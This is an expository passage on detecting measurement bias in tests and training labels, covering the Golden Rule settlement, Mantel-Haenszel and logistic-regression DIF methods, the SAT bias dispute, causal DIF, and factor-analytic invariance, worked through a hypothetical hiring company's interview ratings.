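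*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (Linn and Drasgow, 1987) applied the rule to questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Linn and Drasgow concluded that the rule did not detect biased questions effectively and might undermine the test's reliability and validity. Tesh reports that only 25 of the 85 verbal questions qualified as Type I. The rule excluded many hard questions on which Black and white students had performed similarly, so it could have widened the gap in average scores. Marco found that the largest gaps on the SAT were on medium-difficulty questions. The Rasch model predicts this pattern whenever groups differ in skill, even if every question is fair. Medium-difficulty questions also contribute most to a test's precision.

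### The Georgia experiment

Tesh applied the rule to four tests that the state of Georgia gave to 1,807 students in 1986 and 1987, two in eighth grade and two in tenth. Tesh turned each test into a synthetic test by deleting every question that failed the settlement's thresholds and rescoring the students on the rest. In the table, a gap is the difference between white and Black students' average percentages of correct answers. Reliability measures how consistent the questions are with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1, adjusted for the synthetic test's shorter length.

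| Test | Questions kept | Gap before and after | Reliability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth-grade reading | 108 of 122 | 10.5 → 8.9 points | 0.946 → 0.943 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | 86 of 127 | 14.7 → 10.2 points | 0.948 → 0.933 |
| Tenth-grade reading | 90 of 105 | 11.9 → 10.1 points | 0.933 → 0.929 |
| Tenth-grade mathematics | 71 of 112 | 15.8 → 11.0 points | 0.949 → 0.938 |

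The rule narrowed the gap, which was its most direct purpose. Both groups scored higher on the synthetic tests, and Black students gained more. When Tesh applied the thresholds with no allowance for chance, the gaps fell further, to between 7.7 and 9.3 points, but fewer than half of the mathematics questions remained.

The synthetic versions were slightly less reliable. They also predicted tenth-grade results significantly less well in both subjects, which matters more because Georgia used the eighth-grade tests to find students who were likely to struggle in tenth grade.

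Tesh found no consistent reduction in bias. In mathematics, for example, the relationship between eighth-grade and tenth-grade scores already differed somewhat between Black and white students, and the rule increased the difference. But the original tests had shown little sign of bias, so the rule had little to remove. Tesh acknowledges that the results might be very different for a badly biased test. The experiment also deleted questions without replacing them, whereas the settlement required ETS to try out new ones.

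### The case for the plaintiffs

Shapiro was a consultant to Golden Rule, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in its law firm. They argue that the settlement removes *unnecessary* differences, whatever their cause, and deny that it treats a raw gap as proof of bias. Shapiro told Toch that if two questions cover the same content and are equally difficult, there is no plausible reason to choose the one with the larger gap.

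This careful version of the argument is hard to fault. Under the IRT models, two questions with the same difficulty and discrimination must show the same raw gap if each works the same way in both groups. If their gaps differ by more than chance, at least one of them has DIF. Comparing the raw gaps of such questions can therefore reveal DIF, as a matched comparison can, but it does not show which question has it.

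The settlement did not require the questions to be equal in this sense. It grouped them by subject and set a minimum percentage of correct answers, but it had no requirement for discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. ETS researchers showed why this matters in an experiment with the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to postgraduate study. They built two test sections with small Black–white gaps while keeping the content and average difficulty the same. According to Tesh, reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.71 in one section and from 0.69 to 0.58 in the other because the low-gap questions discriminated less well.

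The results from Illinois were better. Shapiro and colleagues compared passing rates in 1985 and 1987 among candidates with the same level of education, using the Mantel-Haenszel method, which pools comparisons across matched groups. Black candidates' passing rates rose by far more than chance would explain, while white candidates' rates hardly changed. Individual questions were as closely related to the total score as before. Different people took the examination in the two years, so some of the gain may have come from better preparation among Black candidates. ETS had also put its own requirements for the questions' difficulty and statistical discrimination ahead of the ranking by gap. The Illinois results therefore support using raw gaps as a secondary criterion, after a publisher has checked the quality of the questions.

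The psychologist Lloyd Bond proposed something similar. He rejected fixed cut-offs but thought test developers could consider group differences when choosing between questions that were equally good in other respects.

### What ETS and the profession did next

In January 1987, ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, said publicly that the settlement had been a mistake. He later wrote that it had apparently not narrowed the gap, but the full results for 1987 were not yet available. The American Educational Research Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education both opposed wider use of the rule.

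The settlement still had some influence elsewhere. A 1985 settlement over teacher certification in Alabama gave preference to questions with a gap of no more than 5 points. Legislators in several states proposed versions of the Golden Rule procedure, but according to Tesh, none of their bills had become law by 1990. New York did, however, pass a law in 1987 on collecting and analysing data about racial differences in test results.

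In 1987, ETS began using DIF analysis in insurance examinations outside Illinois and in tests for teachers. It compared candidates matched on total score and sent suspicious questions to reviewers.

Shapiro and colleagues objected that this method assumes that the test as a whole is fair. They are right, since a total score, like the hiring company's matching score, cannot reveal a bias that all the items share. But they overstate the problem when they suggest that a single biased question ruins the method, because one question in a test of fifty can change the total by only one mark.

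They also point out that ordinary quality checks can make a test more biased. If a test has 80 fair questions and 20 that favour one group, the total score partly reflects the bias, so the 20 biased questions tend to correlate with it best. A publisher that keeps the questions with the highest correlations will keep those 20 and look for more like them.

### Raw gaps in current rules

The best-known raw comparison in American law is the four-fifths guideline. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies use to enforce the ban on discrimination at work. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of "adverse impact". They call this a rule of thumb rather than a legal definition. An employer whose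 test has an adverse impact must remove the impact or show that the test is related to the job.

The 1985 Illinois passing rates would have failed the four-fifths guideline on both examinations, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.55, although it was unclear whether the law covered licensing tests. A ratio can lead to a different conclusion than a gap in percentage points. For example, selection rates of 10% and 7% differ by 3 points and fail the guideline, while rates of 90% and 73% differ by 17 points and pass it.

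The guideline may not last much longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its "decades-old guidelines" on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, a description that fits the Uniform Guidelines. Rescission would remove the 80% benchmark, but disparate impact claims would remain available because Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Greene's (2026) *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* reports that the EEOC also voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job. Those reports do not cover rejected applicants, so they cannot be used to calculate selection rates, but without them outsiders would have less information about which employers to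 examine.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires raw comparisons for automated hiring tools. An independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The law sets no pass mark for these calculations (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023, *Local Law 144*).

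Filippi and colleagues also show that comparing groups at the median can hide large differences. In one of their examples, two groups both have an average score of 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer who interviewed only people with scores above 60 would select 5% of the first group and 24% of the second. They then examined ten scoring models from a recruitment company, with data on more than 77,000 candidates. In three of the 20 combinations of model and protected characteristic, the median comparison met the four-fifths benchmark while the company's cut-off did not.

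An auditor can avoid this error by using the employer's real cut-off. But the comparison would still be raw, so it could not show whether the tool underrates one group or the groups differ in the skill it measures. Comparing error rates would require reliable information on who was suitable, which auditors often lack.

### Which comparison fits which legal question

A raw gap is the right starting point when the law requires someone to justify unequal results. In American employment law, a raw gap shifts the burden to the employer, who can still win by showing that the test is job-related. Similarly, EU law on indirect discrimination requires an objective justification for a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A provider examining its data under Article 10(2)(f) for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination should therefore calculate raw gaps. The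 college labelled 42% of second-language readers and 60% of first-language readers "ready", a ratio of 0.70. Even if every label is accurate, the college may have to defend its use of the test.

A matched comparison is right when the dispute is about whether a label or score is correct. This question arises from the words "free of errors" in Article 10(3) and from a provider's statement of what its data are supposed to measure. A raw gap proves little about correctness, because it combines impact with any DIF.

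The main objection to matching is that discrimination may have shaped the matching variable. One way this can happen is that the variable measures the construct wrongly, for example when biased raters supply both the label and the score used for matching. In that case, the analyst needs evidence from outside the disputed process, such as the graded computer repair.

Alternatively, the matching variable may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose an employer promotes women more slowly than equally good men but pays everyone in the same grade the same salary. An analyst who matches employees by grade will find no pay gap. That finding is correct within grades, but it would be a misleading defence against a claim that the employer underpays women. The same problem arises if the college matches applicants on mathematical skill and some of them went to worse schools. The matched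 comparison can show that a question is fair to applicants with equal skill, but not that all applicants had an equal chance to acquire that skill.

A provider should therefore report both the raw gap and the matched one, and explain its choice of matching variable. Discrimination law then determines whether the college must address the part of its gap that reflects a real difference in skill.

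## Testing single labels and questions for differential item functioning

The company that hires telephone support staff has chosen a matched comparison for its rating "communicates clearly". For this comparison, an analyst builds the matching score, chooses and purifies the anchor items, tests for a difference between the groups, measures its size, and inspects the content of any item that fails. Large examination publishers do this routinely, but the practice has spread slowly. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF for biology educators, found that none of the 22 articles on a published list of biology concept tests had used DIF analysis.

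### Building the matching score

The matching score is the number of other criteria a candidate met, from 0 to 11. Suppose the company first tries the procedure on 1,400 interviews and sorts the candidates into three score bands.

| Other criteria met | "Yes" for native speakers | "Yes" for non-native speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–4) | 100 of 300 (33.3%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 13.3 points |
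| Middle (5–8) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 20 points |
| High (9–11) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 points |
| All candidates | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 25.5 points |

Half of the non-native speakers are in the low band, compared with 30% of the native speakers, so some of the raw 25.5-point gap may be impact. But there is also a gap within every band.

Using three bands keeps the arithmetic short, but candidates in the same band can have different scores. If most native speakers in the middle band met eight criteria and most non-native speakers met five, part of the gap in that band would also be impact. With all 12,000 interviews, the company can instead compare candidates who have the same score, at each of the twelve possible scores.

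### Choosing and purifying the anchors

The other eleven criteria can serve as anchors only if raters apply them the same way to both groups. Suppose raters also mark non-native speakers down on "explains the steps in order". A non-native speaker with a score of 7 will then tend to be better at the job than a native speaker with a score of 7, and the comparison will understate the bias in "communicates clearly".

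The usual remedy is purification. The analyst tests every criterion, removes those with DIF from the matching score, recalculates the score and tests again, until the list of flagged criteria stops changing. Briggs's online tutorial *Differential Item Functioning* describes lordif, an algorithm that automates this cycle.

Purification makes the score less reliable because it leaves fewer items. *Differential Item Functioning In Licensure Tests* (Plake, 1995) reported that, for this reason, purification was not an accepted practice. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that purification improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can worsen it when items with opposite DIF balance out, as they did in the Mini-Mental State Examination. Zwick recommends purifying if nothing is known about the likely pattern of DIF.

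Raters who dislike an accent would probably mark the same people down on several criteria. The DIF is therefore likely to be in the same direction across those criteria, so the company should purify the matching score.

Purification works only if most of the criteria are sound to begin with, so the company should also choose a few anchors based on their content before it sees any results. "Identifies the likely fault" is a good choice because someone else can check the candidate's answer against the real fault. "Stays calm with an angry caller" is a weaker choice because the rater's impression of the person can more easily influence the rating.

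### Three ways to test the rating

The Mantel-Haenszel method compares the odds of a "yes" within each band and pools the results. In band k, let A and B be the numbers of native speakers with a "yes" and a "no", C and D the same numbers for non-native speakers, and N the total. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

In the low band, the odds of a "yes" are 100 to 200 for native speakers and 40 to 160 for non-native speakers, which makes the odds ratio 2. It is 2.25 in the middle band and 2.67 in the high band. Pooling all three gives

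α = (100×160/500 + 240×90/550 + 240×20/350) / (200×40/500 + 160×60/550 + 60×30/350) = 84.99 / 38.60 = 2.20

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. A native speaker's odds of a "yes" are 2.2 times those of a non-native speaker in the same score band. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.70 to 2.86, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The method works with small groups, and Plake puts the requirement at around 100 people in each. It also suits a compliance file, because a regulator can redo the calculation from one small table. Its main weakness is that it can miss non-uniform DIF. For example, the word problem separated skilled from unskilled readers less sharply in the second-language group than in the first-language group. The odds ratio was 1.49 at high skill and 0.67 at low skill. If each group had as many people at low skill as at high skill, the Mantel-Haenszel ratio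 would be exactly 1, and the method would not flag the question.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF. It predicts the log-odds of a "yes" from the matching score S and the group G, where G is 1 for non-native speakers and 0 for native speakers:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, candidates with the same score have the same chances whatever their first language. If β₃ is zero but β₂ is not, the DIF is uniform. If β₃ is not zero, the gap in log-odds changes with the score, and the DIF is non-uniform.

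With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, β₂ is about −0.8 for the hiring data. β₃ is about −0.13, with a standard error of 0.19, so these interviews provide no good evidence that the DIF is non-uniform. The odds ratios rise from band to band, but chance could easily produce a rise that large.

Logistic regression can use the exact score instead of bands, and the analyst can add other variables, such as the office where the interview took place. But the analyst must assume that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score. The basic version also doesn't account for guessing, which matters more for multiple-choice questions than for ratings.

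The third approach, IRT, replaces the observed score with the latent variable θ. The analyst estimates the item's difficulty b and discrimination a separately for each group, uses the anchors to put both sets of estimates on one scale, and compares them. Lord's test checks whether the differences in a and b are larger than chance would produce. Raju's method measures the area between the two groups' curves, which show how the probability of a "yes" rises with θ.

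Suppose a Rasch model put the difficulty of "communicates clearly" at −0.4 for native speakers and 0.4 for non-native speakers. As in the middle band, a native speaker with θ = 0 would have a 60% chance of a "yes", and a non-native speaker with the same θ would have a 40% chance. When discrimination is equal, the area between the two groups' curves is the difference in difficulty, here 0.8 logits.

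IRT estimates skill more precisely than a count of criteria does, but it needs more people. *Checking Equity* recommends over 500 in each group for a three-parameter model, which also allows for guessing, and Plake gives 1,000 as the usual minimum. The standard models also assume that a single latent variable underlies all the answers, which is doubtful for a list that includes both finding faults and staying calm.

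| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | Works with small groups; anyone can check it by hand | Can miss non-uniform DIF |
| Logistic regression | Separates uniform from non-uniform DIF; accepts extra variables | Treats the observed score as if it were the skill |
| IRT | Estimates skill and item properties together | Needs large groups and a model that fits |

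For the hiring data, a sensible plan is to use Mantel-Haenszel as the main test and logistic regression to look for non-uniform DIF. The company should write this plan down before running the tests, because the choice of method can change the result, as it did with the Mini-Mental data.

A DIF analysis also needs to allow for the number of tests. If none of the twelve criteria has DIF, testing each at the 5% level gives about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. *Checking Equity* recommends the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged criteria.

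### Measuring the size of the gap

ETS converts the Mantel-Haenszel ratio to the scale it uses for the difficulty of questions:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

For "communicates clearly", this is −2.35 × 0.789 = −1.85. A negative value means the item disadvantages the focal group. ETS then sorts items into three categories, ignoring the sign.

| Category | Condition | Equivalent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Δ is below 1 or not significantly different from 0 | Below 1.53, or not significantly different from 1 |
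| B, moderate | Everything between A and C | |
| C, large | Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1 | At least 1.89, and significantly above 1.53 |

The rating belongs in category C because its Δ is above 1.5 and, with a standard error of about 0.31, significantly larger than 1. The word problem that was half a logit harder for second-language readers would have a Δ of −1.18, which would put it in category B if the sample was large enough and in A otherwise.

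Odds ratios are hard to picture, so it helps to express the result in percentage points too. Suppose raters had said "yes" to non-native speakers as often as to native speakers in the same band. The non-native speakers' rate would have been

(33.3% × 200 + 60% × 150 + 80% × 50) / 400 = 49.2%

Their actual rate was 32.5%. The groups' different mix of scores accounts for 8.8 points of the raw 25.5-point gap, and 16.7 points remain after matching. That is about 67 missing "yes" ratings among the 400 non-native speakers in this batch.

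Psychometricians call this calculation standardization. *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias?* (Dorans, 2010) reports that ETS uses the Mantel-Haenszel method to detect DIF on the SAT and standardization to describe it.

Standardization also estimates the average gap that the company promised to keep within five points. The 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 22 points, so the claim in the company's file is false for this batch.

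The ETS categories were designed to help a publisher decide which questions to keep, not to support this kind of promise. A provider could put an item in category A even though the gap exceeded the provider's own tolerance. Zwick found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. Finding few or no items in category C is therefore weak evidence that a data set is free of bias.

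### Inspecting the content

An item flagged for DIF is not necessarily biased. DIF often arises because an item requires a second skill in which the groups differ, and someone has to judge whether that skill is part of the construct being measured.

*Checking Equity* describes a question about childhood illnesses in a Czech medical school's admission test. Women did better on it than men with the same overall knowledge. Experts attributed this to women in the Czech Republic spending more time with children, but the faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. Similarly, Burton and Burton explain that the College Board's science tests sometimes include questions with DIF because the science itself requires mathematics, though the test developers avoid such questions where they can.

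When a second skill causes the DIF, the flagged items tend to share a feature, such as long sentences or a need for algebra. The gap should also shrink when the analyst matches people on that second skill. The hiring company can check this by adding to the logistic regression the listeners' success rate in following each candidate's recorded instructions. If β₂ falls from −0.8 to about zero, the raters were probably responding to a real difference in clarity. If β₂ hardly moves, clarity is not the explanation.

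Talking to people can also reveal the second skill. *Checking Equity* cites research in which students got mathematics questions wrong on paper but could answer them in an interview. One student, who was still learning English, did not know that a "tip" could be money for a waiter.

But expert review cannot replace statistical tests for DIF. In 2023, researchers from Duolingo compared questions written by people and by AI in the company's English test. Human reviewers had checked both kinds for fairness and bias. The two kinds had similar amounts of DIF overall, though the amounts varied for certain groups of test-takers. The researchers concluded that reviewers cannot spot every bias in advance, whether a person or AI wrote the question, and recommended choosing reviewers who reflect the diversity of the test-takers. The comparison covered only uniform DIF and cannot show how much bias the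 reviewers had already removed.

Reviewers can also wrongly conclude that an item is unfair, because once they know it has been flagged, they can usually think of a reason why it might be. The company could guard against this by mixing flagged and unflagged criteria and asking reviewers which ones they expect to disadvantage non-native speakers.

### Bias that the items share

A DIF test compares one item with the rest, so it measures relative bias. Suppose an analyst matches candidates on their total across all twelve criteria and looks at those who met exactly eight. If the non-native speakers in this set did worse than the native speakers on one criterion, they must have done better on others. At every total score, the differences between the two groups add up to zero across the twelve criteria.

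A bias on every criterion therefore goes undetected, and a bias on only some of them produces misleading results. If raters were 0.8 logits too harsh on non-native speakers on six of the twelve criteria, and the criteria were otherwise similar, the analysis would show about 0.4 logits of DIF against non-native speakers on those six and 0.4 logits in their favour on the other six. The analyst could not tell from the ratings alone whether raters had been too harsh on one half or too generous on the other. Purification would not help, because the analyst would not know which half to remove.

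The company leaves the tested criterion out of the score, so the differences no longer have to add up to exactly zero, but the comparison is still relative. Many flagged items in both directions are a warning sign, and the company can then use the graded computer repair as an outside check. If non-native speakers repair computers as well as native speakers but meet fewer of the interview criteria, the raters may be biased on all criteria, or the interview may measure something that the repair does not.

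### False DIF from a noisy score

An unreliable matching score can make a fair item look biased. Some people who met eight criteria were lucky, and others were unlucky. If native speakers are better at the job on average, a native speaker with a score of 8 is more likely to have been unlucky than a non-native speaker with the same score. The native speaker will therefore tend to be the better candidate despite the equal scores, and will tend to do better even on a fair item.

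A simple approximation gives the size of the problem:

remaining difference in skill = (1 − reliability) × average difference between the groups

Suppose the groups really differ by one logit and the score has a reliability of 0.7. Candidates from different groups with equal scores will still differ by 0.3 logits on average. A fair item would then have an odds ratio of about 1.35 and a Δ of −0.7. ETS would call this negligible, but in a data set of 12,000 interviews it would be highly significant.

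Noise of this kind cannot explain most of the DIF in "communicates clearly". With a reliability of 0.7, the groups would have to differ by about 2.6 logits for the noise to produce the whole effect, but their scores in the batch differ by only about half a standard deviation.

A small gap in favour of the higher-scoring group on nearly every item is a sign of false DIF. Test publishers usually reduce false DIF by keeping the tested item in the matching score. This removes it completely when the Rasch model holds and the other items are fair. As a check, the company can repeat its analysis with all twelve criteria in the score.

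Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, show that switching to an IRT score is not enough. In their example, a researcher studying how going to college affects income has to compare equally motivated people but can measure motivation only with a questionnaire. Adjusting for the total score, an IRT estimate or even all the separate answers does not fully remove the difference in motivation. A DIF analysis has the same structure, with group in place of college and the rating in place of income. Perrett and Kanopka solve this by estimating the latent variable and the effect together in one model, so that the result reflects the uncertainty about each person's level.

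### The dispute over the SAT

A long argument about the SAT involved several of these problems. Kulick and Hu (1989) analysed nine administrations of the test in *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty* and found that a question's DIF was generally related to its difficulty.

Among students with similar overall results, white students did better on some of the easier verbal questions and Black students did better on some of the hardest. In 2003, Roy Freedle of ETS argued that this pattern revealed a cultural bias. According to Inside Higher Ed's summary, he theorised that easy questions use expressions common in white society, which white students absorb while growing up, whereas students of any background are more likely to have to learn the harder words. He proposed giving Black students a second score, calculated from only the harder half of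 the verbal test.

Dorans, who also worked at ETS, objected to the way Freedle treated unanswered questions. Freedle had divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted the question. Suppose 40% of a group answer the last question correctly and half the group never reach it. Leaving out those who never reach it doubles the success rate to 80%. When Dorans included everyone, the apparent benefit of the second score became much smaller. Dorans and Zeller also reanalysed the old test editions that Freedle had used and obtained different DIF results (*Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His Proposed Solution*, 2004).

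The hiring company faces a similar choice if raters left "communicates clearly" blank for some candidates. It should calculate the gap twice, once excluding the blanks and once counting them as "no". If the conclusion changes, the company should investigate the blanks before anyone relies on the result.

In *Unfair Treatment?*, Santelices and Wilson (2010) repeated Freedle's analysis with more recent data and concluded that verbal questions did work differently for Black and white students. They found no such pattern in mathematics or for Latino students. Their California data included about 700 Black test-takers for the 1994 edition and 900 for the 1999 edition.

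Dorans replied that these samples were too small. Santelices and Wilson had found correlations of −0.41 and −0.14 between DIF and the percentage of correct answers in two samples that had answered the same 1999 questions. A negative correlation means that Black students did relatively better on the harder questions. Dorans found a correlation of −0.18 in national data for the 1999 edition, with 28,753 Black and 227,931 white test-takers, and −0.02 for the 1994 edition.

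The DIF on individual questions was also small. After matching, the gaps on the 1999 edition ranged from 9 points against Black students to 6 points in their favour. Across six editions used that year, 452 of the 468 verbal questions were in category A, 15 were in B, and one, which favoured Black students, was in C. ETS had screened the questions for DIF before using them, so low figures were to be expected.

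ETS had an obvious interest in defending its test, but Dorans has the better evidence on the size of the effect. DIF and difficulty do seem to be related. Dorans never denied it, and ACT's report *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that other researchers found the same relationship with IRT methods. But the cause need not be cultural. Dorans suggests that hard questions measure lower-scoring students less reliably, which could produce a similar pattern.

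Freedle's remedy would have produced less accurate scores for most of the students it was meant to help. For Black test-takers, the harder half of the verbal test had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easier half.

None of these results can show whether the SAT as a whole is fair to Black students, because the matching score comes from the SAT itself. Dorans accepts that DIF is the wrong tool for judging how colleges use the scores and recommends checking how well the scores predict students' college grades. But that check depends on the grades themselves being fair.

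### From a gap to its cause

DIF shows that equally skilled people get different results, but not why. Suppose the company's interviews took place in two offices. In the middle score band, a lenient rater in one office says "yes" to 70% of candidates and a strict rater in the other says it to 30%, whatever the candidates' first language. If 75% of the native speakers but only 25% of the non-native speakers in this band applied to the lenient rater's office, 60% of native speakers and 40% of non-native speakers will get a "yes". This is the gap in the company's data, even though neither rater treats the two groups differently.

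The labels would still understate non-native speakers' skill, and a system trained on them would learn the error. But to fix the labels, the company would have to make the two offices apply the same standard, because teaching the raters to ignore accents would not help.

Suk and Lyu offer a way to separate such explanations in *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* (2026). They define causal DIF as the difference in how an item works between two hypothetical worlds, one in which everyone was assigned to one group and another in which everyone was assigned to the other. In simplified notation, causal DIF at skill level θ is

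P(Y^(a,θ) = 1) − P(Y^(a′,θ) = 1)

where Y^(a,θ) is the result a person would get if they belonged to group a and had skill θ.

A single world intervention graph is a diagram of one of these worlds, with arrows running from causes to effects. It splits the variable for group into the group a person actually belongs to and the group the thought experiment assigns them to. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) treats a path from the assigned group through skill to the result as permissible, because skill is what the item should measure. An arrow straight from the assigned group to the result is causal DIF. In the company's graph, the office would be a separate variable, linked to both candidates' first language and their ratings. The company could then see that it has to compare candidates within each office.

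According to Suk, ordinary DIF mixes the direct effect with the effect through skill and with outside influences such as the office. This slightly overstates the problem with the effect through skill, because matching on an accurate score removes that effect, although some of it remains if the score is noisy. The causal method's results depend on whether the analyst has drawn the right arrows in the causal diagram, which the data cannot fully confirm. Deciding which paths are permissible also requires judgement about the construct and the purpose of the test.

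Another difficulty is that nobody can assign a person a different first language or sex. Suk and Lyu's second paper, *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), therefore replaces the group with components that someone could change. For students learning English, it separates knowledge of vocabulary from the ability to follow lessons in English. For example, students could solve one question in a 2019 New York State algebra exam only if they knew how many wheels a bicycle and a tricycle have. Poor vocabulary can make this question harder for a student who is good at algebra, which is unfair, whereas trouble following lessons can leave a student knowing less algebra, which is impact.

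They apply the same reasoning to an SAT question about basketball, which showed the largest difference between men's and women's results on the 1987 test. Asking how a woman would have answered with as much exposure to sport as a typical man is much clearer than asking how she would have answered if she had been a man, which has no clear meaning. The remedy would then be to write the question about something else.

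The accent the rater hears is one component the hiring company can change. It could have actors record the same answers in native and non-native accents, check that listeners can follow both equally well, and assign the recordings to raters at random. If raters still say "yes" to "communicates clearly" less often for the non-native accents, the accent itself is lowering the ratings. If they don't, the company should next compare the ratings within each office.

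## Testing whether ratings and composite labels mean the same in each group

So far, the company that hires telephone support staff has tested one rating at a time. But its system learns from a composite label, a single number that combines several ratings, so the company also needs to know how bias in one rating affects the composite.

Suppose the company replaces its twelve yes-or-no criteria with four ratings from 1 to 7, for finding the fault, fixing it, explaining the steps and handling the caller, and uses their average as the label. Multi-group factor analysis can help the company check whether a 5 means the same for native and non-native speakers. It treats the ratings as effects of one latent variable, here skill in solving customers' technical problems, and compares how each rating depends on that skill in each group.

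### The factor model

The model for each rating is

X = ν + λθ + ε

X is the observed rating and θ is the candidate's skill, scaled so that native speakers average 0. The intercept ν (nu) is the average rating of candidates with θ = 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the rating rises when skill rises by one unit. The error ε covers everything else, such as luck and the rater's mood, and averages zero.

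The intercept plays a role similar to item difficulty in IRT, and the loading plays a role similar to item discrimination. The factor model predicts a score rather than a probability, so it suits a seven-point rating better than a yes-or-no answer.

Analysts should enter each rating separately, because opposite biases can cancel out within a subtotal. *The formalization of fairness* (2013) discusses four further problems with testing subtotals. One is that a subtotal may not increase linearly with the latent variable.

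### How one harsh rating affects a cut-off

Suppose all four loadings are 1 and all four intercepts are 4 for native speakers. Non-native speakers have the same average skill, but raters give them 0.8 points less for "explaining the steps" than equally skilled native speakers. The intercept for that rating is therefore 3.2, and the average labels are

native speakers: (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4.0

non-native speakers: (4 + 4 + 4 + 3.2) / 4 = 3.8

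The label is 0.2 lower for non-native speakers, although the groups are equally skilled. To see what this does to a cut-off, suppose skill has a variance of 0.8 in both groups and so does the error in each rating. The label then has a standard deviation of 1, and a normal distribution gives these results:

| Label needed | Native speakers who reach it | Non-native speakers who reach it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
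| 4 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 0.73 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.61 |

With the same bias, the ratings meet the American four-fifths guideline at a cut-off of 4 but fail it at 5. At 5, about 131 of the 3,000 non-native speakers fall below the cut-off because of the harsh rating. Candidates near the cut-off are affected most. A native speaker with θ = 1 has a 50% chance of reaching 5, compared with 33% for an equally skilled non-native speaker.

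Factor analysis can detect this bias because the other three ratings show no gap between groups. If those three are unbiased, 12,000 interviews are enough to estimate its effect on the label to within about 0.01 points.

### Four levels of invariance

Analysts usually test invariance in four steps, each of which requires more of the model to be equal across groups.

| Level | What the model holds equal | What the company could then compare |
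|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which ratings belong to which latent variable | The general structure of the ratings, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much skill varies within each group, and how it relates to other things, such as experience |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average skill |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The groups' chances of passing a cut-off at equal skill |

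**Configural invariance** would fail if the ratings reflected one skill among native speakers but two, such as technical skill and fluency, among non-native speakers. The average of the four ratings would then measure different things in the two groups. To test configural invariance, the analyst fits the model to both groups without requiring any of its estimates to match, and checks that it describes the ratings adequately in each.

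**Metric invariance** would fail if one rating responded less to skill in one group. If "explaining the steps" had a loading of 0.5 for non-native speakers, those with θ = 1 would get a label 0.125 points too low and those with θ = −1 a label 0.125 points too high. Unequal loadings are the factor model's version of non-uniform DIF. The analyst tests metric invariance by setting the loadings equal across groups and checking whether the model fits much worse.

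To test **scalar invariance**, the analyst also forces the intercepts to be equal across groups. This test fails in the example with the harsh rating. Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023) note in *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* that comparisons of total or average scores assume scalar invariance.

**Strict invariance** would fail if raters found non-native speakers harder to judge and so rated them less consistently. Suppose each of their ratings has an error variance of 2.4 instead of 0.8. Equally skilled candidates still get equal labels on average, but a non-native speaker of average skill has a 10% chance of reaching 5, compared with 1% for a native speaker. Among strong candidates (θ = 1.5), the chance is 74% for non-native speakers and 87% for native speakers. The noisier labels therefore help weaker non-native speakers and hurt stronger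 ones. The analyst tests for this by constraining the error variances to be equal across groups.

Many researchers stop at scalar invariance, which is reasonable for comparing averages, but a provider that trains a system to select individuals should also test strict invariance. *Weak measurement invariance with respect to unmeasured variables* (2003) shows that strict invariance can also provide evidence about influences that nobody recorded. For example, if a strong accent lowered one rating, and strong accents were more common among non-native speakers, the intercept for that rating would normally differ between native and non-native speakers.

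Even under strict invariance, people from different groups with the same label can differ in average skill. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that ruling this out also requires the groups to have equal average skill overall and equally reliable scores. The difference comes from the same noise that can produce false DIF.

The effect is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-question resilience scale on which people with more education scored higher on average. The difference between people with equal scores exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only among those who scored 12 or less out of 40.

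### Why the fit cut-offs are disputed

Each step makes the model fit slightly worse, and the analyst has to decide how much worse is too much. The traditional chi-square test checks whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain. As with DIF tests, the result is almost always significant in a large data set, however small the difference.

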